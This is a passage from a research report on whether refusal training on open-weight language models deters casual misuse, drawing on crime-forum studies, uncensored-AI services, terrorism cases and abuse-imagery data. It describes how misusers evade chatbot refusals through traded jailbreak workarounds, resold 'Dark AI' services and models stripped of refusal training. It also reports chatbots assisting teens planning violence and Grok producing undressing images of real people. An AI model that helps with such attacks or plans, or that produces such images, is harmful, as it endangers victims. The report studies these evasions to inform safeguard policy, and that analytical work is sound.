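The effect of safeguards is also hard to separate from the effect of low skill. Some products on the forums claimed to refuse nothing, and they did not help novices much either. If a beginner can't get working malware from an unrestricted chatbot, refusals were probably not the main obstacle. But some of those products ran on weak models, so their failure is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model that has had its refusal training removed.

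The study sorts people by skill, but the casual-misuse argument depends on how hard they will try. A beginner who spends months learning on a crime forum has little skill but is a determined misuser.

### Closed models have more defences

Most of this evidence comes from closed models, whose owners can filter requests, close accounts, limit how much each customer uses, and change the model when a workaround spreads. These measures evidently cause trouble for cybercriminals, because forum members trade in chatbot accounts, ask for help with evading bans, and look for cheap premium access when they reach their usage limits.

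The only safeguard on an unmodified open-weight model running on a home computer is its training to refuse harmful requests. As workarounds for commercial chatbots became short-lived, forum members began sharing established workarounds for models they could run offline. Hughes and colleagues describe those models as "frozen in time". Developers cannot patch a copy on someone's computer, so a workaround that succeeds on it today will still succeed next year.

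Suppose a fraud scheme earns $300 a week for 15 hours' work, or $20 an hour. If the fraudster must spend another five hours every week finding a new workaround, the return falls to $15 an hour, which might be enough to end the scheme. If the same five hours produce a workaround that lasts, the average return over a year falls by only 13 cents an hour, which the fraudster would hardly notice.

The finding that safeguards create friction does not automatically apply to open-weight models. According to the researchers, forum members were discouraged from using those models because they were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. Refusal training causes none of these problems, and all three have since shrunk because open models have improved and hosting companies have begun to run the large ones.

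Refusal training on open-weight models might still be useful as a second barrier. If unmodified open models refused nothing, a person frustrated with ChatGPT could download one, and the safeguards on closed models would achieve less. Refusals on open models may therefore affect people who don't currently use those models. Forum members do compare developers, and have reported that DeepSeek's safeguards were lighter than those on American models. The barrier is low, though, for anyone who knows a lasting workaround or where to find a model with its refusal training removed.

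The forum data do not show how many criminals use open-weight models. Hughes and colleagues counted mentions of six products, all commercial and from American companies, and ChatGPT had the most. They did not include Llama, Qwen, Mistral or DeepSeek in the count. The impression that most forum members prefer mainstream chatbots comes from reading the threads, and the study gives no figure for it.

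In 2025, a forum member described people who gave a locally run open model a false profile, with photos and videos, and let it handle sexual conversations with paying victims. The member said a complicated question was enough to expose it. This is a single second-hand report, but it describes a kind of fraud where a model running at home would be good enough for much of the work.

### Rewording, switching and giving up

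None of these studies tracked what individual criminals did after a refusal. Forum posts can show that some people take a certain route, but not what share do.

Attempts to get past refusals are the best documented. Forum members in Hughes and colleagues' sample seldom worked together on prompts for particular crimes, but they often shared and requested workarounds. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers more than 160 forum conversations. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of its results, members mostly tried to adopt mainstream tools or get around their safeguards.

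Forum posts probably show only a small part of how people get around refusals. Someone whose request is refused can reword it in milder terms without help, and has no reason to post about it. Such rewording may be far more common than the workarounds people trade on forums.

Other people presumably return to tools without AI. The forums are full of pre-made scripts, website templates and guides to fraud, and experienced members often steer beginners towards them. In these cases, a refusal stops someone from using AI but does not prevent the crime. Nobody has counted these cases either, though the continued trade in ready-made scripts suggests that such tools are still easy to get.

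The frustration that Hughes and colleagues found after late 2024 suggests that some people stopped trying. But people who give up leave almost no trace, and the complaints came from people who were still interested enough to post.

A fall in discussion of an AI tool or technique is not good evidence that people have given up on it. Discussion of automated article writing declined steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because the methods had started to work and no longer needed much discussion. Discussion of unrestricted chatbots also declined, which they suggest was because users were disappointed. Both explanations are reasonable, and users' poor reviews of the chatbots support the second, but a decline alone is consistent with either.

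The forum archive could provide a partial answer. Academic researchers can access it under licence, and many posts come from accounts that remain active for some time. Researchers could find members who complained about a refusal and read what they posted in the following weeks. If a member went silent, researchers couldn't tell whether that person had given up or found what they wanted.

Forum members also differ from most misusers because they already have a community they can ask for help. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value that company as much as the knowledge. A teenager who wants to write bullying messages probably has no such community to turn to after a refusal, so displacement is likely to be more common on crime forums than among casual misusers.

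### Buying a chatbot that claims not to refuse

Someone refused by a chatbot can also buy access to one that supposedly never refuses. Such services appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services and projects from February to September 2023. Fourteen were commercial services advertised on underground markets, and the other 198 were publicly available projects. Across them all, it identified eight underlying models and 182 workarounds, and OpenAI's models were the most frequent target.

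The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services. Four ran on OpenAI models, and two more showed signs of doing so. Another two relied on jailbreak prompts. Only one, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2. In 2023, buyers who wanted to avoid a closed model's refusals often got a service that ran on the same company's models.

Buyers also risked getting nothing. The team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum members reported similar experiences with some of these services. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months, equivalent to roughly 250 monthly subscriptions at its advertised price. That is a good income for a small seller, but it does not represent many customers.

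Hughes and colleagues call these products "Dark AI". In their sample, members mostly asked for free access or speculated about how the products might change hacking. Reviews were generally poor, and the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had succeeded with them. In 2024, people who said they had developed one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. It ran on GPT-J, an old base model that had no refusal training to remove.

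The many requests for free access are perhaps the closest thing in the forum data to casual misuse. These people wanted an unrestricted model, but apparently not enough to pay for one. The services in *Malla* charged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, so almost anyone could afford the cheapest. Some of the people asking may have paid later, and others may have been wary of a scam, but the requests suggest that a small price deters at least some would-be misusers.

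The market had not changed much by the time of Dupont and colleagues' study. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a news report on their results, attributes 60% of product mentions to WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT, all of which were already on the 2023 list. Many services still resold a mainstream model with a workaround. Forum members argued about quality, described services that soon disappeared and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Some sellers also offered to host a model for clients who lacked the equipment, which would let them use a stripped model without their own hardware.

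The failings of these services slightly support the argument that refusal training deters casual misuse. Someone who is refused by a model and then loses money to a fraudulent seller may well give up. But buyers no longer have to trust an anonymous seller, because ordinary companies such as Venice.ai and Abliteration now openly offer models with their refusals removed.

### Applications and advice that lead to stripped models

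The clearest evidence that misusers reach stripped models comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a later study by some of the same researchers. Lin and colleagues gathered 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI and found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They could identify the underlying models for only 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored model. As in the study's download counts, "uncensored" covers models that never had refusal training as well as models that have been stripped of it.

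Of the 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling. Some offered more than one. Sexual role-play is probably over-represented because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots.

Even the hacking category includes WhiteRabbitNeo, which Hughes and colleagues describe as a product for penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks that check a system's security. They also found forum members asking for free access to it. Because one product can serve both security testers and criminals, the number of such applications is a poor measure of how many criminals use them.

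The applications make it easy for a user who is refused to switch to another model. About 71% offered a closed model or one with safeguards as well as uncensored ones, often in the same menu.

Some users may not know they are using a stripped model. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, had renamed two stripped models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". The researchers identified them from users' discussions. The casual-misuse argument depends on people having to seek out a stripped model, but customers of this service would get one without looking for it.

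Lin and colleagues also searched three crime forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to run uncensored models at home instead of paying for a product like WormGPT. One user shared a ready-made script for building such a chatbot, with a choice of models. A newcomer who used that script would need far less knowledge than its author.

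There are only twelve guides, but any number of people can read each one. The study does not report how many people read them, tried the instructions or succeeded. Like NPR's example of a forum member who recommended an automated tool for stripping refusals to make scam calls, the study shows that refused users can get this advice, but not how often they take it.

This study and the one by Hughes and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Lin and colleagues searched specifically for uncensored models and found people promoting them. Hughes and colleagues read a much wider range of discussions and found that forum members pointed newcomers towards unrestricted models but rarely described using them. Together, the studies suggest that, up to 2025, anyone who asked on a forum could easily find an uncensored model, but such models were not yet a popular tool for crime.

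The evidence from GitHub is similarly mixed. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models, most with harmless purposes. They classed 14 as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. A later count by 10a Labs was much larger and included hacking tools, partly because it used a broader definition and perhaps also because people had built more of these tools by then.

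### What changed in 2026

The main forum sample ends on 10 December 2025, barely a month after the automated stripping tool came into use. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The extension added about 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years. Forum members evidently began to talk about AI much more, unless the archive started to cover more forums.

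Mentions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, rose rapidly in early 2026. Coding with AI became normal except on the forums most devoted to programming, where many members still look down on it. As before, it mainly benefited people who already had skills.

This suggests that many criminals choose a capable tool over one that never refuses. Most programming for a criminal business is ordinary work, such as building a website or sorting a list of contacts, and seldom triggers a refusal. A person could do nearly all of it with a closed model and use a model stripped of its refusal training only for the few tasks the closed model refuses. A study that records which product people discuss most would miss this occasional use, which matters most for refusal training.

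The 2026 update is also less thorough than the original study. The researchers read 575 threads closely, 548 of which an AI model had selected for their relevance to coding or hacking with AI. In the original study, Hughes and colleagues had warned that such a selection would be "wholly misleading" on its own, because it missed more common uses of AI that showed up in the random samples. The researchers could easily have missed a move towards stripped models for writing scam messages, for example.

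AI companies have newer information about misuse of their own services, but outsiders generally can't check it. Hughes and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by Anthropic on espionage groups that used its coding assistant to automate existing hacking tools. Those groups were determined and used a closed model, so the case has little bearing on casual misuse of open ones. Companies also can't see what a banned customer does next on a home computer.

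The update ended seven weeks before Abliteration began selling access to its stripped version of GLM-5.3. Abliteration's customers avoid the poor quality and hardware costs that put forum members off open models, so the forum studies probably understate how many criminals would use a stripped model now.

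## Which AI tools appear in violent plots and in sexual abuse imagery?

People without technical skill commit many violent attacks and make much of the abusive sexual imagery of real people. In the best-known violent plots involving AI, people used ChatGPT, a closed chatbot, so refusal training on open-weight models played no part. People who use AI to make sexual abuse imagery of children mostly choose altered open-weight image generators, which counts against the casual-misuse argument. But neither finding applies directly to open-weight language models. Public records of plots probably omit people who ran a model at home, and image generators depend less on refusals than language models do.

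### Six plots with a named tool

Tech Against Terrorism, which runs the terrorism benchmark, also tracks real incidents. Its tracker has more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to the group's announcement, passed on by the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). These cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

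The totals don't show how many cases involved closed chatbots, stock open-weight models or stripped ones. Court documents and press reports name the tool in six prominent cases:

- Las Vegas, January 2025: an active-duty US Army Green Beret set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel. He reportedly used ChatGPT to help plan it, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*.
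- Tira, Israel, March 2025: a teenager consulted ChatGPT before an attempted stabbing at a police station, according to an indictment listed by the AI Incident Database (2026).
- Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates, as DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* refers to Finnish court records showing that the attacker also used ChatGPT to research the stabbing.
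- Pacific Palisades, California, 2025: the man suspected of starting a deadly wildfire had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities, and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire that starts from a dropped cigarette (also from DW).
- British Columbia, February 2026: an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting had discussed violence with ChatGPT. In July, DW reported that the province would sue OpenAI for failing to report it.
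- Paris: investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosives for attacks on the Louvre and on Jewish residents. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*.

On the public evidence, all six cases involved a closed chatbot, and none involved an open-weight model, with or without its refusal training. But these cases aren't a random sample, because they are the ones that attracted attention. Even if the tracker includes all six, it also covers at least two dozen other cases and ten other tools, some of which may be open-weight.

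The number of deaths is a poor measure of how much AI contributed. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a Middle East Media Research Institute study that includes the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. If Tech Against Terrorism also counts it, the fire accounts for about a sixth of the deaths in the tracker. The AI use in this case involved pictures of burning cities and a question about legal liability, which would not have helped anyone start the fire.

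The six cases also mostly reflect choices people made in 2025 or earlier, because a trial comes long after the planning. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a notable rise that year in the use of AI to plan attacks. Stripped models became much more plentiful only at the end of 2025, and hosted versions of the large ones came later.

### Records favour chatbots that keep logs

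Investigators can get evidence of a ChatGPT conversation from two places, the suspect's devices and OpenAI. The company can also notice a conversation and report it before anyone is hurt, which British Columbia's government thinks it should have done. A conversation with a model running on a home computer exists only on that computer, so police have to seize it, recognise the program and hope that it saved the chats.

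According to DW, one expert told the UK parliament that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contain chat logs. In most of these cases, the public learns from such logs that AI was involved. DW adds that security agencies often don't release details of how a plotter used AI, so journalists depend on what comes out in court.

This bias could be large enough to explain why all six cases involved ChatGPT. Suppose that half of the plotters who use AI run a model at home, and that this use is a tenth as likely to become public as the use of a closed chatbot. Closed chatbots would then make up ten of every eleven public cases, and six cases drawn at random would all involve them about 56% of the time. If both kinds of use were equally likely to become public, that would happen less than 2% of the time. The one-tenth is a guess, but the calculation shows that many plotters could be running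 models at home even though none appear in the six cases.

The bias has limits, though, because police normally search the computers of people they arrest for terrorism or mass murder, and prosecutors would have good reason to mention a chatbot advertised as uncensored. If plotters commonly used models with their refusal training removed, at least a few such cases should have reached court by now. Police could help settle the question by recording which AI programs and models, if any, they find on every computer they seize from a suspected attacker.

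### Evidence that doesn't depend on logs

Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of two jihadist factions in northeast Nigeria, both offshoots of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees described using AI for help with weapons, planning attacks, avoiding detection and reviewing missions afterwards. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

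None of the six tools is a model stripped of its refusal training, even though the interviews would have revealed tools that leave no record with a company. Two of them, Meta's assistant and DeepSeek, ran on open-weight models, but the fighters probably used the hosted versions, with any filters the companies had added.

The fighters were determined misusers. In AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one former fighter says foreign trainers gathered senior members in a room and demonstrated chatbots on a projector. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had specialised AI units and got around some safeguards. Even with training and time, the fighters seem to have relied on mainstream chatbots and worked on the wording of their requests.

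The interviewees were mid-level commanders and specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Stripped models were weaker and harder to use then. A list of tools that people remember also doesn't show how often they used each one. The study is therefore good evidence that a violent group can make do with mainstream products, but poor evidence of what such a group would choose now.

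Online supporters of extremist groups behave in a similar way. DW describes research by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an American organisation that counters online threats (and is unrelated to the Chinese developer of Kimi). They saw supporters trade prompts and links to conversations, work out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Those who split the cost evidently value the closed chatbot's quality or convenience, since they could run an open-weight model with no refusals for free.

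At least one user of a pro-ISIS chat room has claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower, according to an NPR report citing the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors such groups. The user may have been boasting. "Uncensored" could mean a model stripped of its refusal training and run on a home computer, a website that hosts such a model, or an ordinary chatbot used with a workaround. The post shows that the idea of an uncensored model has reached at least one such chat room, but not that anyone there has planned an attack with one.

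### Plotters may not have needed a stripped model

If plotters do mostly use closed chatbots, the casual-misuse argument is much less relevant to political violence. But the same evidence offers some support for the argument's view of human behaviour. People planning serious crimes typed their plans into a famous product that keeps records, when a more private one was available, apparently because the famous one was most convenient.

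*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a reason to expect this. New methods are risky for terrorists because a bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Familiar methods work well enough, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. CSIS expects terrorists to rely on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, which include open-weight models. Terrorists' preference for easy, familiar tools will stop favouring closed chatbots if models stripped of refusal training become equally easy to use and familiar.

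The known plotters also had little reason to switch from closed chatbots, which often helped them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence, and eight of the chatbots assisted. According to SOFX, Claude was the only one that reliably discouraged the plans, and it refused in 68% of its responses. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% but still sometimes gave usable information.

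Much of what attackers ask for is also hard to recognise as dangerous. A stabbing needs no technical instructions, and two of the six cases were stabbings or attempted stabbings. According to DW, models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark refused only about a third of requests about knives and other edged weapons, a much lower share than for explosives. A manifesto can look like a political essay, and the suspect in the Palisades case could have asked a lawyer the same question about cigarettes.

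The absence of models stripped of refusal training from these cases therefore doesn't show that plotters give up when a model refuses them, because they may not have met many refusals. If closed chatbots became stricter about violence, more people would have a reason to look elsewhere, and refusals on stock open-weight models would matter more.

Refusals might also do some good even if a plotter can find the same information elsewhere. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a bomb-making coach is different from a bomb-making manual. Klein told DW that a chatbot can speed up a person's path to violence by validating their grievances, though she saw no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some stripped models cheerfully praise the idea of building a bomb.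 A model that refuses at least doesn't offer that encouragement, which could plausibly matter to an isolated person who is still undecided, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### Altered models and child sexual abuse material

By contrast, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI, according to Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update. They cite a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down; a 2025 study of deepfake generators by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt; and 2024 figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse in the United States.

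The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has since repeated the finding in *Harm without limits* (2026), which says that open-source systems, meaning models that anyone can download and alter, "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. These models run on the offender's own computer, accept any prompt and have no effective moderation. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a conference talk by Casper (2025), gives the same finding and the same reason, but takes both from the IWF. Casper also helped to write the November 2025 update. The claim therefore has less independent support than the number of sources suggests.

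The IWF doesn't say what percentage of the material comes from altered models. Its statement is a judgement by analysts who see the material and read offenders' forums every day, so they have better information than almost anyone else. Some files also contain data about the software and models used to make them, although offenders can delete it. This evidence doesn't depend on a company's logs, so it avoids the main problem with the records of violent plots.

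Evidence from dark-web forums has a different bias, because people who discuss their methods there are likely to be the most committed, and a person who makes one image with an app and tells nobody would not show up. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of real victims and child actors. Most were small add-ons that change what a larger model produces. Some threads where people share such models have had tens of thousands of views. As with stripped language models, a few people do the technical work and many others download the result.

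In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which is consistent with offenders adopting open models as soon as the models can do what they want. But the IWF warns that its count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so video production may not have risen 260-fold.

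This evidence counts against the casual-misuse argument's second premise, that most misusers run the stock model. Many offenders who make sexual abuse imagery with AI look for altered versions, share them and teach one another to use them. The IWF points out that ordinary users were able to join in once it no longer took skill.

However, their main motive seems to be privacy. They worry about surveillance, stored data and being traced. The IWF's analysts have seen offenders advise one another not to use hosted tools such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and some forums ban members who try. These offenders would want a model on their own computer even if hosted tools never refused, so their choice is not simply a response to refusals.

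### Nudify apps and Grok

Teenagers who make sexual images of classmates are closer to the casual misuser that the argument has in mind. The IWF describes several cases:

- In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or spread the images.
- In Romania, a male high school student used deepfake technology to "undress" 11 classmates.
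- In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of deepfakes from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

Probably few of these teenagers altered an image generator themselves, since a nudify app only requires its user to supply a photograph. The app's developer chooses the underlying model and decides what it will refuse, so a stock model's safeguards can affect the user only if the developer keeps them. If the developer built the app on an altered open-weight model, the user would be running one without having looked for it, like the customers of the role-play service that had renamed its stripped models. The IWF says that single applications now combine functions that once needed several tools, so users need no technical expertise.

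Grok, xAI's chatbot, was a mainstream product with few such barriers. It is built into the social network X, where users can address it in a public reply. In late December 2025 and January 2026, many users asked it to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. X responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers and then by blocking some edits of real people.

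People could make one of these images by writing a single sentence under somebody's post, so the episode involved people who had probably never thought of installing an image generator. Offenders on dark-web forums avoided the same company's image tools because they feared being traced, while people on X requested images under their own accounts. This suggests that casual and determined misusers choose tools differently, and that a tool with few obstacles draws in people who would not have looked for one.

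The restrictions are harder to learn from. Counting sexualised images on X before and after them would show whether the number fell there, but not how many users moved to nudify apps, where their images would not be counted. A drop could also reflect the new charge or waning interest in a public fad, rather than refusals.

If the easiest tool to reach will make a harmful image, people with little commitment to making one will use it. Refusal training on an open-weight model can help prevent this when an app or website offers the stock version unchanged, but not when the company offering the model wants it to comply.

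### How much carries over to language models

Hardly any of the language models in the violent plots are open-weight. The abuse material does involve open-weight models, but hardly any refusals, because an image generator that people run at home usually doesn't produce written refusals. Its safeguards are mainly a filter that checks the prompt or the finished picture, and the removal of sexual or abusive images from the training data. A user can leave out the filter. Offenders who get around it have shown that they will bypass a weak safeguard, but this isn't evidence of how they would respond to a written refusal.

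Unlike stripping refusals from a language model, altering an image generator usually adds an ability, such as producing the face of a particular person. Someone who wants such a picture needs an altered model, or an app with similar abilities, however permissive the stock model is. But a stock language model can already write a threatening message, and a person it refuses may only need to reword the request. People would therefore probably turn to altered language models less often than the popularity of altered image models suggests.

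The wish for privacy applies better to other kinds of misuse, but not to every user. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are illegal in many countries, and lawmakers have begun to target the models too. When the IWF published its report, a British bill to ban making, possessing or supplying image generators for child sexual abuse was close to becoming law. Asking a chatbot for a cruel message or a false invoice carries much less risk in itself. Some users ignore privacy even when they have a great deal to lose, as did the people who typed their plans for violence into ChatGPT.

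How often people use a tool also affects which one they choose. People who make abuse material tend to collect and exchange it, so they get repeated use from a private model that takes an afternoon to set up. Fraudsters who need new messages every day are in a similar position. A teenager who wants to humiliate one classmate has less reason to spend that time and will probably use whatever app a friend suggests.

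In the imagery evidence, the closest example of language-model misuse is a kind of chatbot that the IWF found on the open web. These services invite users to act out scenarios of child sexual abuse in text, and some have also displayed AI-made images of abuse. A user needs only a browser. The IWF's summary doesn't identify the models behind these services, but operators who want such conversations have an obvious reason to choose models whose refusal training has been removed. In this case, refusal training on the original model would at most make the operator's work slightly harder and wouldn't discourage users.

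The Singapore Consensus, a joint statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and recommends it against both child abuse imagery and weapons development. But the November 2025 update cautions that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as building weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A model needs specialised knowledge to help with a weapon, but it can learn to write insults from almost any large body of text. Developers of open-weight language models therefore can't easily replace refusals with filtered data to prevent bullying, harassment and crude fraud.

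## How much harm could refusal training on open-weight models prevent?

If casual misusers cause half of the harm that people do with open-weight models, refusal training might prevent about 6% of the total. If they cause only 5% of the harm, the figure falls to about 1%. Both figures are calculated from guessed inputs, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect. They depend mainly on the share of refused people who give up and the share of the harm that casual misusers cause, and nobody has measured either.

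### A formula for the harm prevented

The first premise of the casual-misuse argument, that many would-be misusers use open-weight models, determines how much harm is at stake. The other three premises determine what share of that harm refusals prevent. For any group of misusers,

share prevented = *s* × *r* × *g*

where *s* is the share of the group who start with a stock model, *r* is the chance that the model refuses them, and *g* is the chance that a refused person gives up. (In the formula for downloads, *s* stood for the share of users who run a stripped model.)

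Casual and determined misusers need separate calculations, because they differ on all three inputs. If casual misusers cause a share *h* of the harm, then

total prevented = *h* × (*s* × *r* × *g* for casual misusers) + (1 − *h*) × (*s* × *r* × *g* for determined misusers)

The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Casual misusers | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a stock model (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
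| Stock model refuses them (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Give up after a refusal (*g*) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Share of the group's harm prevented | 12% | 0.3% |

If each group causes half the harm, refusals prevent 6.15% of the total. If casual misusers cause 5%, refusals prevent 0.9%.

An *r* of 0.5 is lower than most refusal tests suggest, because a casual misuser may word a request mildly or send several. The value is slightly higher for determined misusers, on the assumption that their requests are more obviously dangerous.

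"Harm" here means the extra harm that open-weight models make possible, so it leaves out a fraud that someone would have committed without one.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also subtract the risk that exists without the AI system. They wrote their method for hosted models, but it offers a more precise way to think about *g*. The developer records how long testers take to get harmful requests answered, then compares those times with an estimate of how long would-be misusers would try before giving up.

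When an open-weight model refuses a request, it delays the person only for as long as they need to reword the request or find a stripped version of the model. If that takes 20 minutes, *g* is the share of refused people who won't spend the 20 minutes. *g* falls as stripped models become easier to find. Researchers could estimate the delay by timing volunteers with no AI experience, but the volunteers' patience would be weak evidence of how long someone with a harmful aim would keep trying.

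Clymer and colleagues focus on large-scale harm, and their definitions exclude casual misusers. Their "novice" has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. But they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and anyone that persistent is a determined misuser, even if unskilled.

The formula also treats giving up as all or nothing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of cyber attacks into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. A refusal might reduce any of these. For example, a fraudster who carries on after a refusal may send fewer messages. To allow for this, *g* can stand for the average reduction in harm among refused people. If 5% of refused determined misusers give up and the other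 95% each cause 10% less harm, *g* rises from 0.05 to 0.145. Refusals then prevent 0.9% of that group's harm instead of 0.3%.

### Which inputs matter most

Within a group, doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the share of harm prevented. Some of the guesses for these inputs could plausibly be further off than others. Each row of the table below changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. Casual misusers cause half the harm in every row except the last.

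| Input | Plausible range | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers who start with a stock model | 0.5 to 0.95 | 3.9% to 7.3% |
| Chance that the stock model refuses them | 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.6% to 11% |
| Chance that they give up | 0.05 to 0.7 | 1.2% to 14% |
| Casual misusers' share of the harm | 5% to 80% | 0.9% to 9.7% |

The choice of model matters least. Even if casual misusers were ten times as likely as the average user to run a model with its refusals removed, about half of them would still start with an unmodified one. The range for refusals is wider because unmodified models refuse most openly harmful requests but often answer harmful ones that look like ordinary work. It could widen further because developers who adapt a model for harmless purposes sometimes weaken its refusals by accident.

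The chance that a refused person gives up has the largest effect on the estimate. Its range is wide because the evidence from crime forums shows what some refused people do next, but not how many do it. The share of harm has almost as large an effect. Nine cybersecurity experts who made estimates for Murray and colleagues had a similar difficulty, disagreeing far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities.

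The assumptions about determined misusers have little effect on the estimate when casual misusers cause half the harm. Raising the share of determined misusers who start with a stock model from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the harm prevented only from 6.15% to 6.75% of the total. But if determined misusers cause 95% of the harm, the same change increases it from 0.9% to 2.0%. A value of 0.1 may well be too low, because violent plotters and jihadist fighters have mostly used mainstream products. But the fighters also worked on the wording of their requests, which suggests that few determined people give up after a refusal.

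Refusals prevent 0.3% of the harm if all four inputs in the table take their least favourable values, and 48% if they all take their most favourable. A supporter and a critic could therefore use the same formula and choose values that support their own view. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem, and Zhang proposes that developers state their assumptions about the misuser before running them, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's analysis in advance. Anyone who estimates *s*, *r* and *g* for a new model could do the same.

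### Counts of incidents and totals of harm

A minority of offenders commits most crime, both offline and online. Buil-Gil and Saldaña-Taboada (2021), in *Offending concentration on the internet*, analysed 186,735 reports that victims made to a public website between May 2017 and October 2020. Most concerned blackmail, ransomware or sextortion (threats to publish sexual material about the victim). Each report gave the Bitcoin address (similar to an account number) where the offender wanted to be paid. The 1% of addresses with the most reports accounted for 31.1% of all reports, and the top 10% for 60.7%. Online crime was somewhat more concentrated than offline crime, probably because one person can send the same threat to thousands of people.

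The addresses with the most reports did not receive the most money. The correlation between reports and money received was only 0.16, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly. One possible reason is that when a crude threat goes to thousands of people, many are annoyed enough to report it but few believe it.

Addresses are an imperfect stand-in for people, because one person can own many. An offender who creates a new address for each victim would look like many occasional offenders. The payments also include any legal transactions that went through the same address. The study therefore can't show how much harm the most active offenders cause, but it suggests that the number of reports is a poor measure of that harm.

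The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows a similar mismatch between types of crime. It covers about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with total losses of $20.9 billion:

- Phishing and spoofing (messages from a forged sender) accounted for 19% of complaints but 1% of losses, an average of about $1,100 per complaint.
- Investment fraud accounted for 7% of complaints but 41% of losses, an average of about $118,500 per complaint.

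Phishing may do more damage than this suggests, because a phishing message can be the first step in a fraud that the FBI records under another heading. Even so, a safeguard that prevented only common frauds with small losses would reduce complaints by a much larger share than total losses.

Refusals can likewise stop a much larger share of misusers than of harm. Suppose that 90 casual misusers cause $1,000 of harm each and ten determined misusers cause $100,000 each. With the inputs from the first example, refusals stop about 11 of the 100 misusers, nearly all of them casual. That prevents $13,800 of the $1.09 million in total harm, or 1.3%.

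### What casual misusers could cause

The casual share varies so much between types of harm that a single average would be misleading. No source measures it directly for any type, but some evidence narrows the possibilities.

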